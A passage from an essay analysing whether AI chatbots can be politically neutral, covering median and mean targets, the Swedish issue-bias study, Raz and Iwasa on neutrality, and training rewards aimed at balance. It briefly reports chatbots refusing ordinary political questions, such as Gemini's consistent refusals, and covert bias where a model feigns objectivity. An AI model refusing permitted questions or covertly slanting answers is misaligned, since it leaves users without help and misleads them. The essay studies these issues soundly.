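The other middles may also move, depending on how they are calculated. Suppose nine council members are at −5, −5, −3, −1, 0, +1, +3, +5 and +5, and the two at +5 move to +9.

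| Measure of the middle | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the outermost members | 0 | +2 |
| Mean | 0 | +0.89 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |

The mean moves by the total shift, 8 points, divided by the nine members. In a large population, a few people would hardly affect it, but a whole party that hardened its views would. The median does not move until somebody crosses it. This also makes it resistant to exaggeration, which is part of its appeal as a fair compromise. A member who really holds +5 can pull the mean and the halfway point to the right by claiming to hold +9, but can't move the median that way.

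The median is less stable in a sharply divided population. If 49 people are at −5 and 51 are at +5, the median is +5. If two of the 51 change sides, the median falls to −5, while the mean moves only from +0.1 to −0.1. The halfway point between the camps stays at 0, so none of the three measures is the most stable in every situation.

A developer that promises to keep its model halfway between the parties gives each party some control over the model, because a party that radicalises moves the midpoint towards itself. The developer would then have to retrain the model to match the new midpoint, and it could describe the new version as restoring balance.

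### Models with a date

A language model learns from text written before a cutoff date, and much of that text may be years older than the model. Suppose a model's training text about same-sex couples came in equal parts from 2004, 2008 and 2026, and the writers' views matched the polls from those years. A model that reproduced the average view would be at +0.05, almost exactly the civil-union position, while Americans in 2026 averaged +0.45. In real training, recent text may be far more plentiful, and developers adjust the model's behaviour afterwards. The example shows only that a model can reflect its sources accurately and still be out of date.

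In 2025, Brookings tested whether chatbots' politics had shifted with Washington's after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Its researchers gave seven chatbots the Political Compass and a 16-question Pew Research Center quiz that sorts people into political types. Five were mainstream products (ChatGPT, Claude, Llama, Gemini and Grok), and two came from conservative social media companies. The researchers asked each question in a new chat, recorded three answers and used the most frequent one. They reused the wording of Rozado's 2024 prompts to compare their results with his.

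Grok had moved noticeably to the right on the Political Compass, but Brookings found no evidence of a meaningful rightward shift in the other mainstream chatbots, which still leaned left when they answered. Gemini consistently refused to answer, so it provides no evidence either way, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than its predecessor. The models are now at least a year old, so the result describes how companies reacted in the first months of the administration.

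Even Grok's shift depended on the test, since Pew's quiz classed Grok as an "establishment liberal". The shift also doesn't show that Grok's answers were following public opinion. Brookings thinks the most likely cause is fine-tuning, the further training a company uses to adjust a finished model. In July 2025, Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The version released the next day named low fertility rates instead.

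Whether the other chatbots were neutral in not changing their answers depends on which year's public opinion they are measured against. A chatbot that has kept endorsing same-sex marriage in exactly the same words since 2022 is now further from the average Republican. Republican users who compared it with their own changed views could reasonably conclude that it now leaned further left, though someone who compared its earlier and later answers would find no change.

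A developer might prefer a chatbot to follow public opinion, because a system that serves everyone should not be tied to the opinions of one year. This is clearly right when the chatbot is asked what the public thinks. For example, it would be wrong to give 71% as the current level of support for same-sex marriage. Following the public is much harder to defend when the chatbot is asked whether same-sex couples should be allowed to marry. A chatbot that followed the polls would have become slightly less favourable after 2023, without any new argument or fact about marriage. It would also pass on the effects of every successful campaign to change opinion, whoever paid for it.

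Leaving the model unchanged avoids that problem but gives lasting authority to the opinions of the year in which the developer stopped adjusting it. A developer can defend either policy, but has to explain why the opinions of a particular year deserve weight, and cannot do so by pointing to a score of zero.

### Linking one year's scale to another's

Political scientists face a similar difficulty with legislatures. If they analyse each year's votes separately and set the average member at zero, the average is zero every year, however far the legislature has moved. So they link the years through members who served in more than one.

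Suppose three members scored −4, 0 and +5 in 2005 and −6, −2 and +3 in 2025. All three appear to have moved 2 points to the left. If their views stayed the same, however, the chamber's average moved 2 points to the right. Adding 2 to every 2025 score then puts both years on the 2005 scale, where the 2025 zero becomes +2. When the gaps between the members have changed too, researchers also stretch or compress one of the scales.

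Researchers can use this method to compare legislators who never served together. Hardly anyone sat in Congress in both 1955 and 2025, but a chain of overlapping careers connects the two years. Researchers can also use it to separate changes caused by new members from changes among members who stayed.

The weak point is the assumption that the members who link the years don't change their positions. If all three had moved 2 points to the left while the chamber's average stayed put, their scores would be exactly the same. Politicians do change their minds, as Obama did on same-sex marriage between 2008 and 2012. An analyst who treated him as a fixed point on that subject would mistake his change for a change in the scale. One version of the best-known scores for Congress, developed by Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, lets each member drift steadily over a career. That is more realistic, but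 researchers still have to assume something about how members move. Votes on new issues also make the years harder to compare, because the main conflict in 2025 may not be the one that divided members in 1955.

An open-weight language model, whose internal numbers anyone can download, is a better link between years than any politician because it stays the same as long as somebody keeps a copy. If researchers give it the same questions under the same settings in 2026 and 2030, and its *z*-score against the public changes by more than its answers vary from run to run, the public has moved. They could then put both years' results on one scale and report whether a new model had moved as well. But as with Hofstede's constant, the comparisons would not depend on where researchers put the zero, so they would not show which year's middle is neutral, or whether any of them is.

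### Covering the window instead of its middle

Because the middle is unstable, some researchers have stopped looking for a single position. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) introduced Overton pluralism, in which a model gives the whole range of reasonable answers to a question rather than picking one. Asked in 2004 about the law on same-sex couples, such a model would have presented the cases for marriage, civil unions and no recognition, without having to identify which was in the middle.

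Later benchmarks measure how much of the range a model covers. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two. OvertonBench, by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, bases its coverage score on human judgements of whether answers represent people's viewpoints. PluralEval, by Mundada and colleagues, extracts single opinions from real online discussions, groups similar ones, and uses AI judges to decide which groups appear in a model's answer.

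Giving a centrist answer is different from covering the range of views in a debate. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports a moderate negative correlation between OvertonBench scores and political neutrality, so more neutral answers tended to cover fewer views. A correlation of that size allows many exceptions, but it is evidence against treating a cautious centrist answer as a summary of the debate. The paper also describes how Azzopardi and Moshfeghi map which political views a model will express and which it refuses to express. For instance, two models may both average zero even though one will argue any position from −6 to +6 and the other only positions from −1 to +1.

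A model can also describe both sides of a question and still steer the reader towards one. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave models medical cases in which ethical values conflicted. The models wrote an explanation and then recommended one of two options. On average, they scored 0.86 out of 1 for mentioning the values that favoured each option, but only 0.61 for giving both sides equal emphasis. Their recommendations were highly consistent.

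Overton pluralism also requires defining where the window ends. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* warns that if the window is badly defined, models may create a false balance between views that do not deserve equal standing. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can raise its coverage by generating more views, including ones that nobody supports. The review therefore says evaluators should check whether people actually hold or can defend the views a model presents, and ask who supplied the reference set. It also suggests letting that set vary between groups, which would require someone to choose the groups.

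One way to set the edges of the window is to include every view with at least a minimum share of supporters. With a minimum of 15%, all three views on same-sex couples were inside the window in Gallup's poll of November 2004. In the Ipsos poll of 2026, marriage (56%) and no recognition (18%) remained inside, but civil unions (11%) dropped out. A model that followed this rule would present the two poles and omit the old compromise between them. Lowering the minimum to 10% would bring civil unions back, and raising it to 20% would leave only marriage.

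## Why the centre is itself a position

The argument's third premise is that an answer favouring neither pole favours nothing. We can test this separately from the other two premises by assuming that everyone agrees where the zero is and that a model's score of zero describes its answers correctly. Those answers might still favour the people who already hold the middle view.

Iwasa (2010) illustrates this in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* with an example of three people. A state provides a single good, which people want in different amounts, and too much is as unsatisfactory as too little. One person wants −4 and another wants 6. The state can be neutral between them by providing 1, which is 5 points from each. Then a third person joins who wants exactly 1. The mean is still 1, but providing it now gives the third person exactly what they want and leaves the other two 5 points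 away. No value is equally far from all three. With many people who want different amounts, Iwasa puts the chance that a neutral value exists at almost zero.

Premise 3 holds when there are only two people, but fails once someone takes a middle position. In a run-off between two candidates, for instance, there is no moderate candidate for the midpoint to favour.

The conclusion that neutrality is impossible depends on the further premise that neutrality means equal distance, which has strange results. Iwasa points out that the state could come close to neutrality by providing 1,000, an amount nobody wants. The distances would then be 1,004, 999 and 994, which are proportionally almost equal. In points, though, the gap between the best-served and worst-served people would be 10, compared with 5 when the state provides 1.

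The results are stranger in two dimensions. If the three people are at (−4, 0), (6, 0) and (1, 1), the point (1, −12) is 13 from each of them, while (1, 0) is only 5, 5 and 1 away. By the standard of equal distance, the state should choose (1, −12), even though all three people would prefer (1, 0).

Other definitions of neutrality depend on intentions or reasons instead of distances. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) quotes John Rawls, for whom neutrality may mean that the state does nothing intended to favour one comprehensive doctrine over another. A state that settled on 1 before the third person arrived did not intend to favour anyone. Charles Larmore, whom Iwasa quotes, calls principles neutral if people can justify them without appealing to controversial views of the good life, and "split the difference" might qualify. However, neither definition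 supports premise 3, because the person who wants 1 still gets exactly what they want.

### Helping, hindering and the baseline

Iwasa prefers a stricter definition by the philosopher Joseph Raz, whose book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) has a section titled "The Impossibility of Strict Political Neutrality". Under this definition, someone who can affect the fortunes of two parties is neutral only if he "helps or hinders them to an equal degree" and does so because the effect is equal. Raz calls this principled neutrality. If the effects are equal for some other reason, the neutrality is only a by-product. A tiny language model that guesses its answers might be neutral as a by-product, but it could not be neutral on principle.

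We can only tell whether an act helps or hinders someone by comparing it with a baseline. The table shows what happens to the three people when the state starts to provide 1, depending on what it provided before.

| Earlier provision | Person who wants −4 | Person who wants 1 | Person who wants 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 5 points worse off | 5 points better off | 5 points better off |
| 1 | No change | No change | No change |
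| 6 | 5 points better off | 5 points better off | 5 points worse off |

The same provision favours one pole in the first row and the other in the last. In the middle row it neither helps nor hinders anyone, but only because the state already provided what the third person wanted.

In Iwasa's account, Raz argues that there are always several baselines, which lead to conflicting verdicts, and no rational grounds for preferring one to another. Raz's example is Uruguay during the war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Uruguay had no relations with either country, but it could perhaps have supplied both with a useful commodity that only one of them was short of. If failing to help counts as hindering, Uruguay had to send that country supplies to be neutral. But by the common understanding of neutrality, Uruguay would have stopped being neutral if it had started sending militarily useful goods to one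 side.

Wojciech Sadurski replied in 1990 that Uruguay did have a neutral course. Both countries entered the war with rational expectations about their resources, including which foreign suppliers they could rely on. Neither could count on Uruguay, so staying out hindered neither. Iwasa answers that rational expectations can differ even in the same circumstances, depending on what people assume, so they don't necessarily identify the neutral act.

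This answer shows that expectations don't always determine whether an act is neutral, but they seem to in Uruguay's case. Help that everyone expects is a bigger problem for Sadurski. If Uruguay had announced years earlier that it would arm Ethiopia, both sides would have planned for it, but the weapons would still have helped Ethiopia. Similarly, a company that openly advertised a partisan chatbot would meet everyone's expectations without being neutral.

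Some institutions set the baseline by rule. In Sweden, a candidate for prime minister wins unless more than half of the 349 members of parliament vote against. In November 2021, 117 members voted for Magdalena Andersson and 174 against, and she won because 57 abstained. If the rule had required a simple majority of votes cast, she would have lost with the same abstentions.

Even when the baseline is clear, neutrality need not be fair. Raz takes an example from Alan Montefiore in which two children ask their father to intervene in a dispute. The older and stronger child will win whether the father refuses or helps both equally. The father is neutral by Raz's definition, but the weaker child has reason to find this, in Montefiore's words, "a very odd form of neutrality".

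A chatbot can affect a race between a well-known incumbent and an obscure challenger whether or not it discusses the candidates. If it declines to discuss them, voters rely on what they already know, which favours the incumbent. If it describes both at equal length, the challenger probably gains more. An auditor might score both responses as zero, the midpoint of the scale.

Raz also distinguishes between comprehensive neutrality, which covers everything useful in a conflict, and narrow neutrality, which covers only what the parties want because of the conflict. Supplying one side with weapons violates narrow neutrality, while continuing to supply it with food violates only comprehensive neutrality. Raz thinks conflicts over how to live are comprehensive because they involve the whole of life. Sadurski considers many of them more limited. If a militantly atheist state prevents a man from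 becoming a priest, extra opportunities in sport or travel won't satisfy him, so the state can confine itself to the resources his vocation requires. Iwasa objects that a state that gives him the chance to become a priest favours religious freedom over the wishes of people who want an atheist community.

The objection applies less to chatbots than to states, because a country can have only one law on religious orders, while a chatbot can help one user write a sermon and the next write an atheist pamphlet.

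### The content of moderate views

Fisher and colleagues apply Iwasa's argument to AI. They argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate views between left and right "are a political position themselves".

Moderate views are as definite as the alternatives when written out as policies, though they can sound emptier because people often describe them by the extremes they avoid. A law that allows abortion until the fifteenth week, for example, lies between a complete ban and no limit. It prohibits some abortions that one side regards as a woman's right and allows others that the other side regards as killing. Legislators also have to decide on exceptions and on penalties for doctors who break the law.

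Advice in the middle of the individualism scale also takes a position. A chatbot might advise the person with an ailing father and a job offer abroad to take the job, pay for a carer and fly home once a month. This costs money, requires an employer who grants leave, and assumes that a child may partly meet a duty to a parent by paying someone else. A committed collectivist could object that she is abandoning her father, and a committed individualist could object that he has no claim on her salary.

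Centrists also tend to share broader commitments, such as a preference for gradual change and some trust in existing institutions. Someone who believes those institutions cause the problem disagrees with the centre as much as with the opposite pole.

Fisher and colleagues give further reasons for concluding that political neutrality is impossible. Endorsing neutrality means endorsing particular values, such as tolerance and civility. Inaction favours the stronger side. Evaluators can't foresee all the consequences of an answer or be sure of a developer's intentions. Even a model that is neutral on average may be biased in a particular reply, because its output is partly random. Iwasa, drawing on Michael Perry, argues that anyone who tries to justify neutral politics already prefers one conception of politics to its rivals, such as theocracy.

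The argument about moderates does not establish that conclusion, because it shows only that the midpoint is not neutral. Neutrality may not be a point on the scale at all. A librarian who orders books from every party can treat the parties evenly without holding a view halfway between them. Not all philosophers have given up on neutrality either. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten acknowledges that the idea has fallen out of favour since its brief ascendancy in the 1970s and 1980s, but he reinterprets and defends it. Fisher and colleagues themselves accept Raz's remark that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways of approximating it.

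### Chatbots and the Swedish Centre Party

The Centre Party, one of eight parties in the Swedish parliament, is a social-liberal party with agrarian roots that supports enterprise, decentralisation and rural interests. The full headline of Dagens PS's *Forskare*, an article about a study of AI models, translates as "Researchers: This is why the AI chatbots are Centre Party supporters". But the article reports that five of six models ended up in the middle and that none clearly preferred any party.

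Chalmers University of Technology's press release about the study, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), also reports no clear preference for a party. In it, Bastiaan Bruinsma, the political scientist who led the work, says the models often end up "somewhere towards the middle" of Swedish politics.

For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models write Swedish texts on 107 policy proposals before the election of September 2026. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as a policy brief or a social media post, and with three framings. In the neutral framing they only named the proposal, and in the other two they told the model to argue that it was a good idea or a bad one. This produced 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 responses in total.

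An AI judge sorted each text into one of five grades, from arguing only for the proposal to arguing only against it, or marked it as a refusal. The researchers converted the grades to numbers from +2 to −2. They then compared each model's average on the neutral prompts with the positions of the parties on 97 of the proposals. (The researchers have not yet finished checking the judge against human coders.)

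The Social Democrats were numerically closest to all six models, but the margins were tiny. ChatGPT was on average 1.52 points from both the Social Democrats and the Centre Party, and the two distances differed by less than 0.001. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no model's distances to the parties differed significantly. This is a good reason not to call the chatbots Social Democrats, but it doesn't prove that they are equally close to every party.

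The way the parties are scored also makes a cautious model look centrist. The party positions come from Sweden's online voting guides, which code every party as −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each proposal, never 0. A model that wrote only balanced texts would therefore be between 1 and 2 points from every party. Its nearest party would be the one that most often gave a mild answer, whether it was on the left or the right. ChatGPT produced mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, and its distances from the eight parties range only from 1.52 to 1.78.

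Bluewin's *L'intelligenza artificiale è davvero neutrale?* (2026) describes a similar effect in a Hochschule München study, in which researchers gave ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek 38 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting guide. The chatbots often chose "neutral", which parties hardly ever do, and this often put them in an intermediate position. They still leaned towards the centre-left overall. ChatGPT's agreement score was 0.58 with the Greens and 0.26 with the conservative CDU/CSU.

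On individual issues, the Centre Party is not always in the centre. On the Swedish proposal to introduce a third legal gender, the Centre Party, the Greens and the Left Party were completely in favour (+2), the Liberals were mildly against (−1), and the other four parties were completely against (−2). The unweighted average of the eight parties is −0.375. Grok, the model that the press release singles out as different, was the closest to that average, at −0.459. The other five models averaged +0.827.

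Grok's mild average score also combines very different texts. Grok argued for a third legal gender in 12 texts and against it in 37, wrote 25 balanced texts, and refused three times. A reader would usually have received a one-sided text.

When asked to argue for the proposal, the models did so in 83% to 93% of cases, and when asked to argue against it, they did so in 97% to 99%. Raz separates the question of whether people have an equal chance of acting on the views they already hold from the question of whether they are equally likely to adopt one view as another. A chatbot that writes for both sides on request does fairly well at giving people an equal chance to act on their existing views, even if the texts it writes when no side is requested make them more likely to adopt one view than another.

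The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports a less centrist result from a *Washington Post* test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both perspectives in 93%. The two tests used different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other. Bruinsma and colleagues note that an earlier American study with a similar design found all models closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that political context matters, since Sweden is generally further left than the United States.

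### Decisions without a middle

A chatbot can write a balanced text about a third legal gender, but the Swedish parliament has to decide whether to introduce one. The same is true of two other proposals in the study, adopting the euro and leaving NATO. Politicians can often invent an intermediate option, such as a trial period or an exemption, but then they have to vote for or against it.

A model that can answer only Yes or No averages zero on a question only if it gives each answer equally often. If users asked whether Sweden should leave NATO, the model would tell half of them Yes and the other half No.

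A No vote keeps the existing law, which suits the people who like that law, so it is not the same as abstaining. The Swiss models that rejected nearly every proposal therefore did not stay out of politics, even if they rejected progressive and conservative proposals equally often.

The objection that a chatbot rarely has to decide holds while the system only provides information. It can explain the arguments and leave the vote to the user, and the consumer apps in the test that IBTimes UK reported declined to name a candidate. But if a user asks an AI assistant to answer a job offer by midnight on her behalf, the assistant can accept, decline or let the deadline pass, which may amount to declining. It can return the decision to her, which is often right, but there is still no middle answer to send to the employer.

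### Middle positions that do not add up

A respondent who takes the middle position on every issue may end up with a programme that no government could carry out. The table shows what three voters want from a national budget in which taxes and spending are currently both 100. The deficit is spending minus taxes, and the example ignores any effect of taxes on economic growth.

| | Taxes | Spending | Deficit |
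|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Second voter | 90 | 110 | 20 |
| Third voter | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| Median on each issue | 90 | 110 | 0 |
| Mean on each issue | 96.7 | 103.3 | 6.7 |

Each voter's wishes are consistent. The first wants a smaller state, the second is willing to borrow, and the third will pay higher taxes for more services. Two of the three agree on each question, so the median positions are lower taxes, higher spending and a balanced budget. These positions can't be combined, because spending of 110 and taxes of 90 produce a deficit of 20.

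The means do fit together, because average spending minus average taxes equals the average deficit, but two of the three voters reject that deficit. Averaging also doesn't help with yes-or-no questions, since a parliament voting on whether to abolish a tax deduction can't abolish two-thirds of it.

If developers adjust a chatbot one question at a time, it could end up supporting a set of policies that is unaffordable as a whole, without anyone noticing. The Swedish list of proposals includes lowering taxes, investing more in defence and raising the child allowance. Bruinsma and colleagues compared the models' positions on each proposal separately and did not test whether the proposals a model supported were affordable together.

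A developer could avoid the inconsistency by comparing complete programmes instead of single answers. In the example, that would mean giving up lower taxes, as the third voter does, higher spending, as the first does, or the balanced budget, as the second does. The developer would therefore have to side with one of the voters or adopt a compromise that none of them proposed.

### The middle and the truth

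A centrist view can be a position, have opponents and still be correct. Someone might have excellent reasons to support a fifteen-week limit on abortion or the compromise about the ailing father, but those reasons would have to concern abortion or family duties, not the view's place in the middle.

The argument to moderation is the fallacy of inferring that a claim is true because it lies between two others. If one person believes that the Earth is 6,000 years old and another that it is about 4.5 billion, it does not follow that the Earth is about 2.25 billion years old. Premise 3 is a different claim, that the midpoint is neutral. A developer can accept it without believing that the midpoint is true, just as a centrist can believe that the centre is right without pretending that it is neutral.

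Middle values are sometimes useful evidence. If many people independently guess the weight of an ox and are as likely to guess too high as too low, the average is usually better than most of the guesses. Political poles rarely meet these conditions, since parties copy their members' opinions and may exaggerate their demands in order to bargain.

Aiming for a score of zero can nevertheless lead a developer into the fallacy when a test contains factual questions. Suppose 4 items on a 20-item test, scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), concern established facts such as human-caused climate change, and the accurate answer to each is scored −2. A model that answers these four correctly and averages zero on the 16 value questions has an overall average of −8/20, or −0.4. To bring that average to zero, the developer could either make the model misstate the facts or make it take a side by shifting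 its answers to the value questions an average of half a point to the right.

A model that presents every viewpoint can also create a false balance, which Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism". They note that the available information may differ in quality between political viewpoints, so a developer who insists on equal representation may have to include worse sources.

Rozado recommends that AI systems be accurate about facts and neutral about lawful normative views. This is a good rule where the two can be separated, but many political items mix them. Agreement with "More offences should result in treatment rather than imprisonment", from the Swedish list, depends partly on whether treatment prevents more crime and partly on how much criminals deserve punishment. Two people who value public safety and punishment in the same way may still answer differently because they disagree about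 what treatment achieves.

Suppose one respondent supports treatment only if it cuts reoffending by at least 5 percentage points. An early study finds a 10-point reduction, so the respondent agrees with the item and scores +1. Better studies then find a 2-point reduction, so the respondent disagrees and scores −1. The score changes sign even though the respondent's values stay the same. A developer who retrained a model to reverse such a shift would be making it ignore evidence.

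Researchers can split an item of this kind into two questions. The first is how large the effect is, and they grade the answer for accuracy. The second is what the courts should do if the effect is, for instance, 5 points, and only this answer counts towards the value score. The method works best when the facts are well established, because when experts disagree about the size of the effect, researchers also have to decide which estimates are credible.

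A correct fact can also stop being politically neutral when it is used as an answer. Fisher and colleagues describe a user who asks what share of the budget should go to schools. A model might reply only that the current share is 30%. Even if that is accurate, the user could take it as an endorsement of current spending.

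## Aiming for the centre as a value choice

A researcher who reports that a model scores −0.4 on a left-right test makes a claim about the model that other researchers can check. A developer who retrains the model until it scores zero treats zero as the score a model ought to have. So does a website that ranks models by their distance from zero, or a government that buys models because they score close to it. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that studies which give opinion tests to language models often find scores away from zero but don't argue that zero is neutral.

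### A penalty needs a target

To train a model towards a particular score, developers can add a penalty to whatever else the training minimises:

total loss = other losses + λ × |*s* − *c*|

Here *s* is the model's score, *c* is the target, and λ (lambda) sets how much the developer will give up elsewhere to get closer to the target. A test measures *s*, but the developer has to choose *c*, because any score is compatible with any target. A poll might place the median voter at −1, but that wouldn't imply that a model should match the median voter. Writing the penalty as λ × |*s*| also chooses a target, because it sets *c* to 0. Nadeem and colleagues made this choice when they defined successful steering as a fall in the absolute distance from zero.

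Suppose the halfway point between a country's two parties is +1 and its median voter is at −1. Model A scores −2, model B scores +1.5, and λ is 1.

| Target | *c* | Penalty for model A | Penalty for model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the parties | +1 | 3 | 0.5 | B |
| Median voter | −1 | 1 | 2.5 | A |

Both targets are defensible, but they rank the models in opposite orders. This happens whenever two targets lie on opposite sides of the point halfway between the models' scores, which is −0.25 here.

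Better techniques for changing a model's political leaning don't determine which leaning it should have. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that researchers can steer a model by altering the output of a few internal components while it runs, but they first have to choose a leaning to steer it towards. *Aligning LLMs on a Budget* (2025) has separate reward scales for left, centre and right ideology, each from 0 to 5. On the centre scale, 5 means a response is very much aligned with centrist ideology and 0 means it is apolitical. A developer who uses these scales has to decide whether to reward centrist responses or apolitical ones.

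Public rankings such as Trakkr's and Promptfoo's set *c* to zero when they list models by closeness to the centre. Such a ranking can reward the wrong model. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, for example, the smallest Gemma model would outrank a larger one because the smallest model's answers barely depend on the questions. Penalising distance from zero on Tam's internal axis would be equally misguided, because it would push an assistant towards the Democratic side even though its text was already balanced.

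A penalty on the average score also does not account for positions on individual issues. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and voters. Many models looked moderate overall only because strongly partisan positions offset each other. A model could be further left than firm Democrats on one topic and further right than firm Republicans on another, and its penalty could still be close to zero.

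### Balance between two anchor texts

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that builds a middle score into its reward. The method aims to remove covert political bias, meaning that a model treats matching topics from opposing sides differently without openly taking a side. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity on request but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam.

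Phan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts. Half asked how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position is, and the reward for these depended only on how helpful the reply was. The other half asked the model to "tell me about" a controversial topic. Gemini 3.1 Pro had written two anchor texts for each topic, one as a secret left-wing activist trying to seem objective and one as a right-wing counterpart.

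An AI judge rated each reply from 1 (left-leaning) to 5 (right-leaning), with 3 as the balanced midpoint. A reply rated 3 earned 4 points, a 2 or 4 earned 2, and a 1 or 5 earned 1. The reward multiplied these points by 3 for a substantive reply, by 1 for a noncommittal one, and by 0 for a broken one.

A balanced and substantive reply therefore earns 12. A balanced but noncommittal reply earns 4, less than the 6 for a substantive reply that leans slightly to one side. In this reward, *c* is 3, and the multipliers are similar to λ in that they determine how much balance the developers will trade for substance.

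Phan and colleagues use the five-point scale only in training. For the evaluation, they wrote matching prompts about 50 pairs of topics, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or collectivism (which they code as left) and individualism (right). GPT-5.5 rated each pair of replies for uneven treatment on a three-point scale, and rated the helpfulness of each reply separately. This evaluation has no anchor texts and no midpoint between left and right.

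Training raised Qwen's even-treatment score from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the other models, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%, respectively.

The training also shifted the model's policy preferences. On an axis where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7 (a language model simulated the politicians' answers), the model moved from −8.1 to −5.0. Phan and colleagues describe the new preferences as more centrist, but caution that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus position. As another choice of *c*, they suggest that developers might aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly selected people who deliberate on policy.

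Phan and colleagues also acknowledge that if the anchor texts are asymmetric, training builds that asymmetry into the model's definition of balance. They audited four models as possible writers of anchors. Gemini's two texts differed enough to be usable on 97.6% of topics, compared with 44.6% for GPT-5.5. But the audit only checked whether either text leaned the wrong way and how easily a judge could tell the two apart, not whether they leaned equally far. If the left-wing text were at −6 on a common scale and the right-wing one at +4, their midpoint would be −1. The judge also works from a list of manipulation techniques, which may limit this kind of error.

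Another test in the same paper has a target that is easier to justify. It estimates how many people from one group a model treats as equivalent to a given number from another, with a target ratio of 1. This target comes from the moral principle that people's lives count equally, and few readers would think it came from the measurement. The midpoint between two anchor texts needs the same kind of justification.

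### What US agencies have to buy

Governments can also set a target through what they buy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed in July, sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily access them. The Office of Management and Budget's December guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), restates both conditions.

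Neither the neutrality principle nor the guidance defines neutrality as a midpoint. The guidance requires agencies to request four things from a vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- documentation of the model, system or data
- resources for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics, but the guidance does not set a pass mark. It tells agencies to make the requirements a condition of payment, so they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The Department of Energy (2026) has since issued an acquisition letter that applies the guidance to its own purchases.

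The neutrality principle, read literally, could count against a midpoint target, because a developer who deliberately trains a model to endorse moderate policies has built in political judgments and would seem to need to disclose them. But a vendor who has to show that a model is neutral may find that a score near zero is the easiest evidence to produce, and the guidance does not forbid using it.

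The order's preamble calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" one of the most pervasive and destructive ideologies in AI. If agencies enforced the principle mainly against that ideology, a model that leaned the other way could pass. The problem would be enforcement, because the principle itself applies to all partisan judgments.

### Largest distance, total distance and majority votes

There are better reasons for choosing the centre than the claim that it involves no value choice, and two of them are mathematical. The point halfway between the outermost users minimises the model's largest distance from any user (a minimax rule), while the median minimises its total distance from all users. For five users at −3, −2, −1, +4 and +7 on a scale from −10 to +10, the halfway point is +2 and the median is −1.

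| Target | *c* | Largest distance | Total distance | Vote against the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median user | −1 | 8 | 16 | – |
| Midpoint of the scale | 0 | 7 | 17 | Loses 3–2 |
| Mean | +1 | 6 | 18 | Loses 3–2 |
| Halfway between the outermost users | +2 | 5 | 19 | Loses 3–2 |

Each step to the right moves the model closer to two users and further from three, so the largest distance falls by 1 and the total distance rises by 1. No target minimises both measures, and the midpoint of the scale doesn't minimise either of them.

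Minimising the largest distance gives priority to the person the model serves worst, even if only one person is in that position. If 99 users are at −2 and one is at +8, the rule sets *c* at +3. Compared with setting *c* at −2, this moves the 99 users from a perfect match to a distance of 5 points and reduces the last user's distance from 10 points to 5. This is reasonable if 10 points is intolerable and 5 is merely annoying, but a developer needs a view about harm to judge that. The rule also lets the outermost user move the target by becoming more extreme. As in Iwasa's example, it gives anyone who already holds the middle view exactly what they want.

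Stray and colleagues mention a similar rule, which maximises the approval of the less satisfied side, and they appeal to John Rawls's idea that people should choose principles without knowing their own position in society. But approval differs from distance, because a model on a line between two people can only move closer to one by moving away from the other, whereas both may approve of the same well-written reply. Concern for the worst-served user can therefore be a reason to write better replies instead of more central ones.

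Choosing the median relies on different values, namely that everyone counts equally and that majorities should decide. The median also beats any other option in a majority vote if all opinions lie on one line and people prefer whatever is nearest to them. An option to its right loses because the median person and everyone further left prefer the median, and the same is true in reverse for options to its left.

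The guarantee fails when there is more than one dimension. If three people divide $90 by majority vote, an equal split loses to one that gives two of them $45 each. The person left with nothing can then offer one of those two $60 and keep $30, which also wins by two votes to one, and every other division can lose in the same way. Politics involves taxes, immigration, religion and much else, so there may be no position that a majority prefers to every other.

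A majority vote also ignores how much people care. In the five-user example, the median would still be −1 if the two users on the right cared ten times as much about the issue as the other three.

### Hedging between moral views

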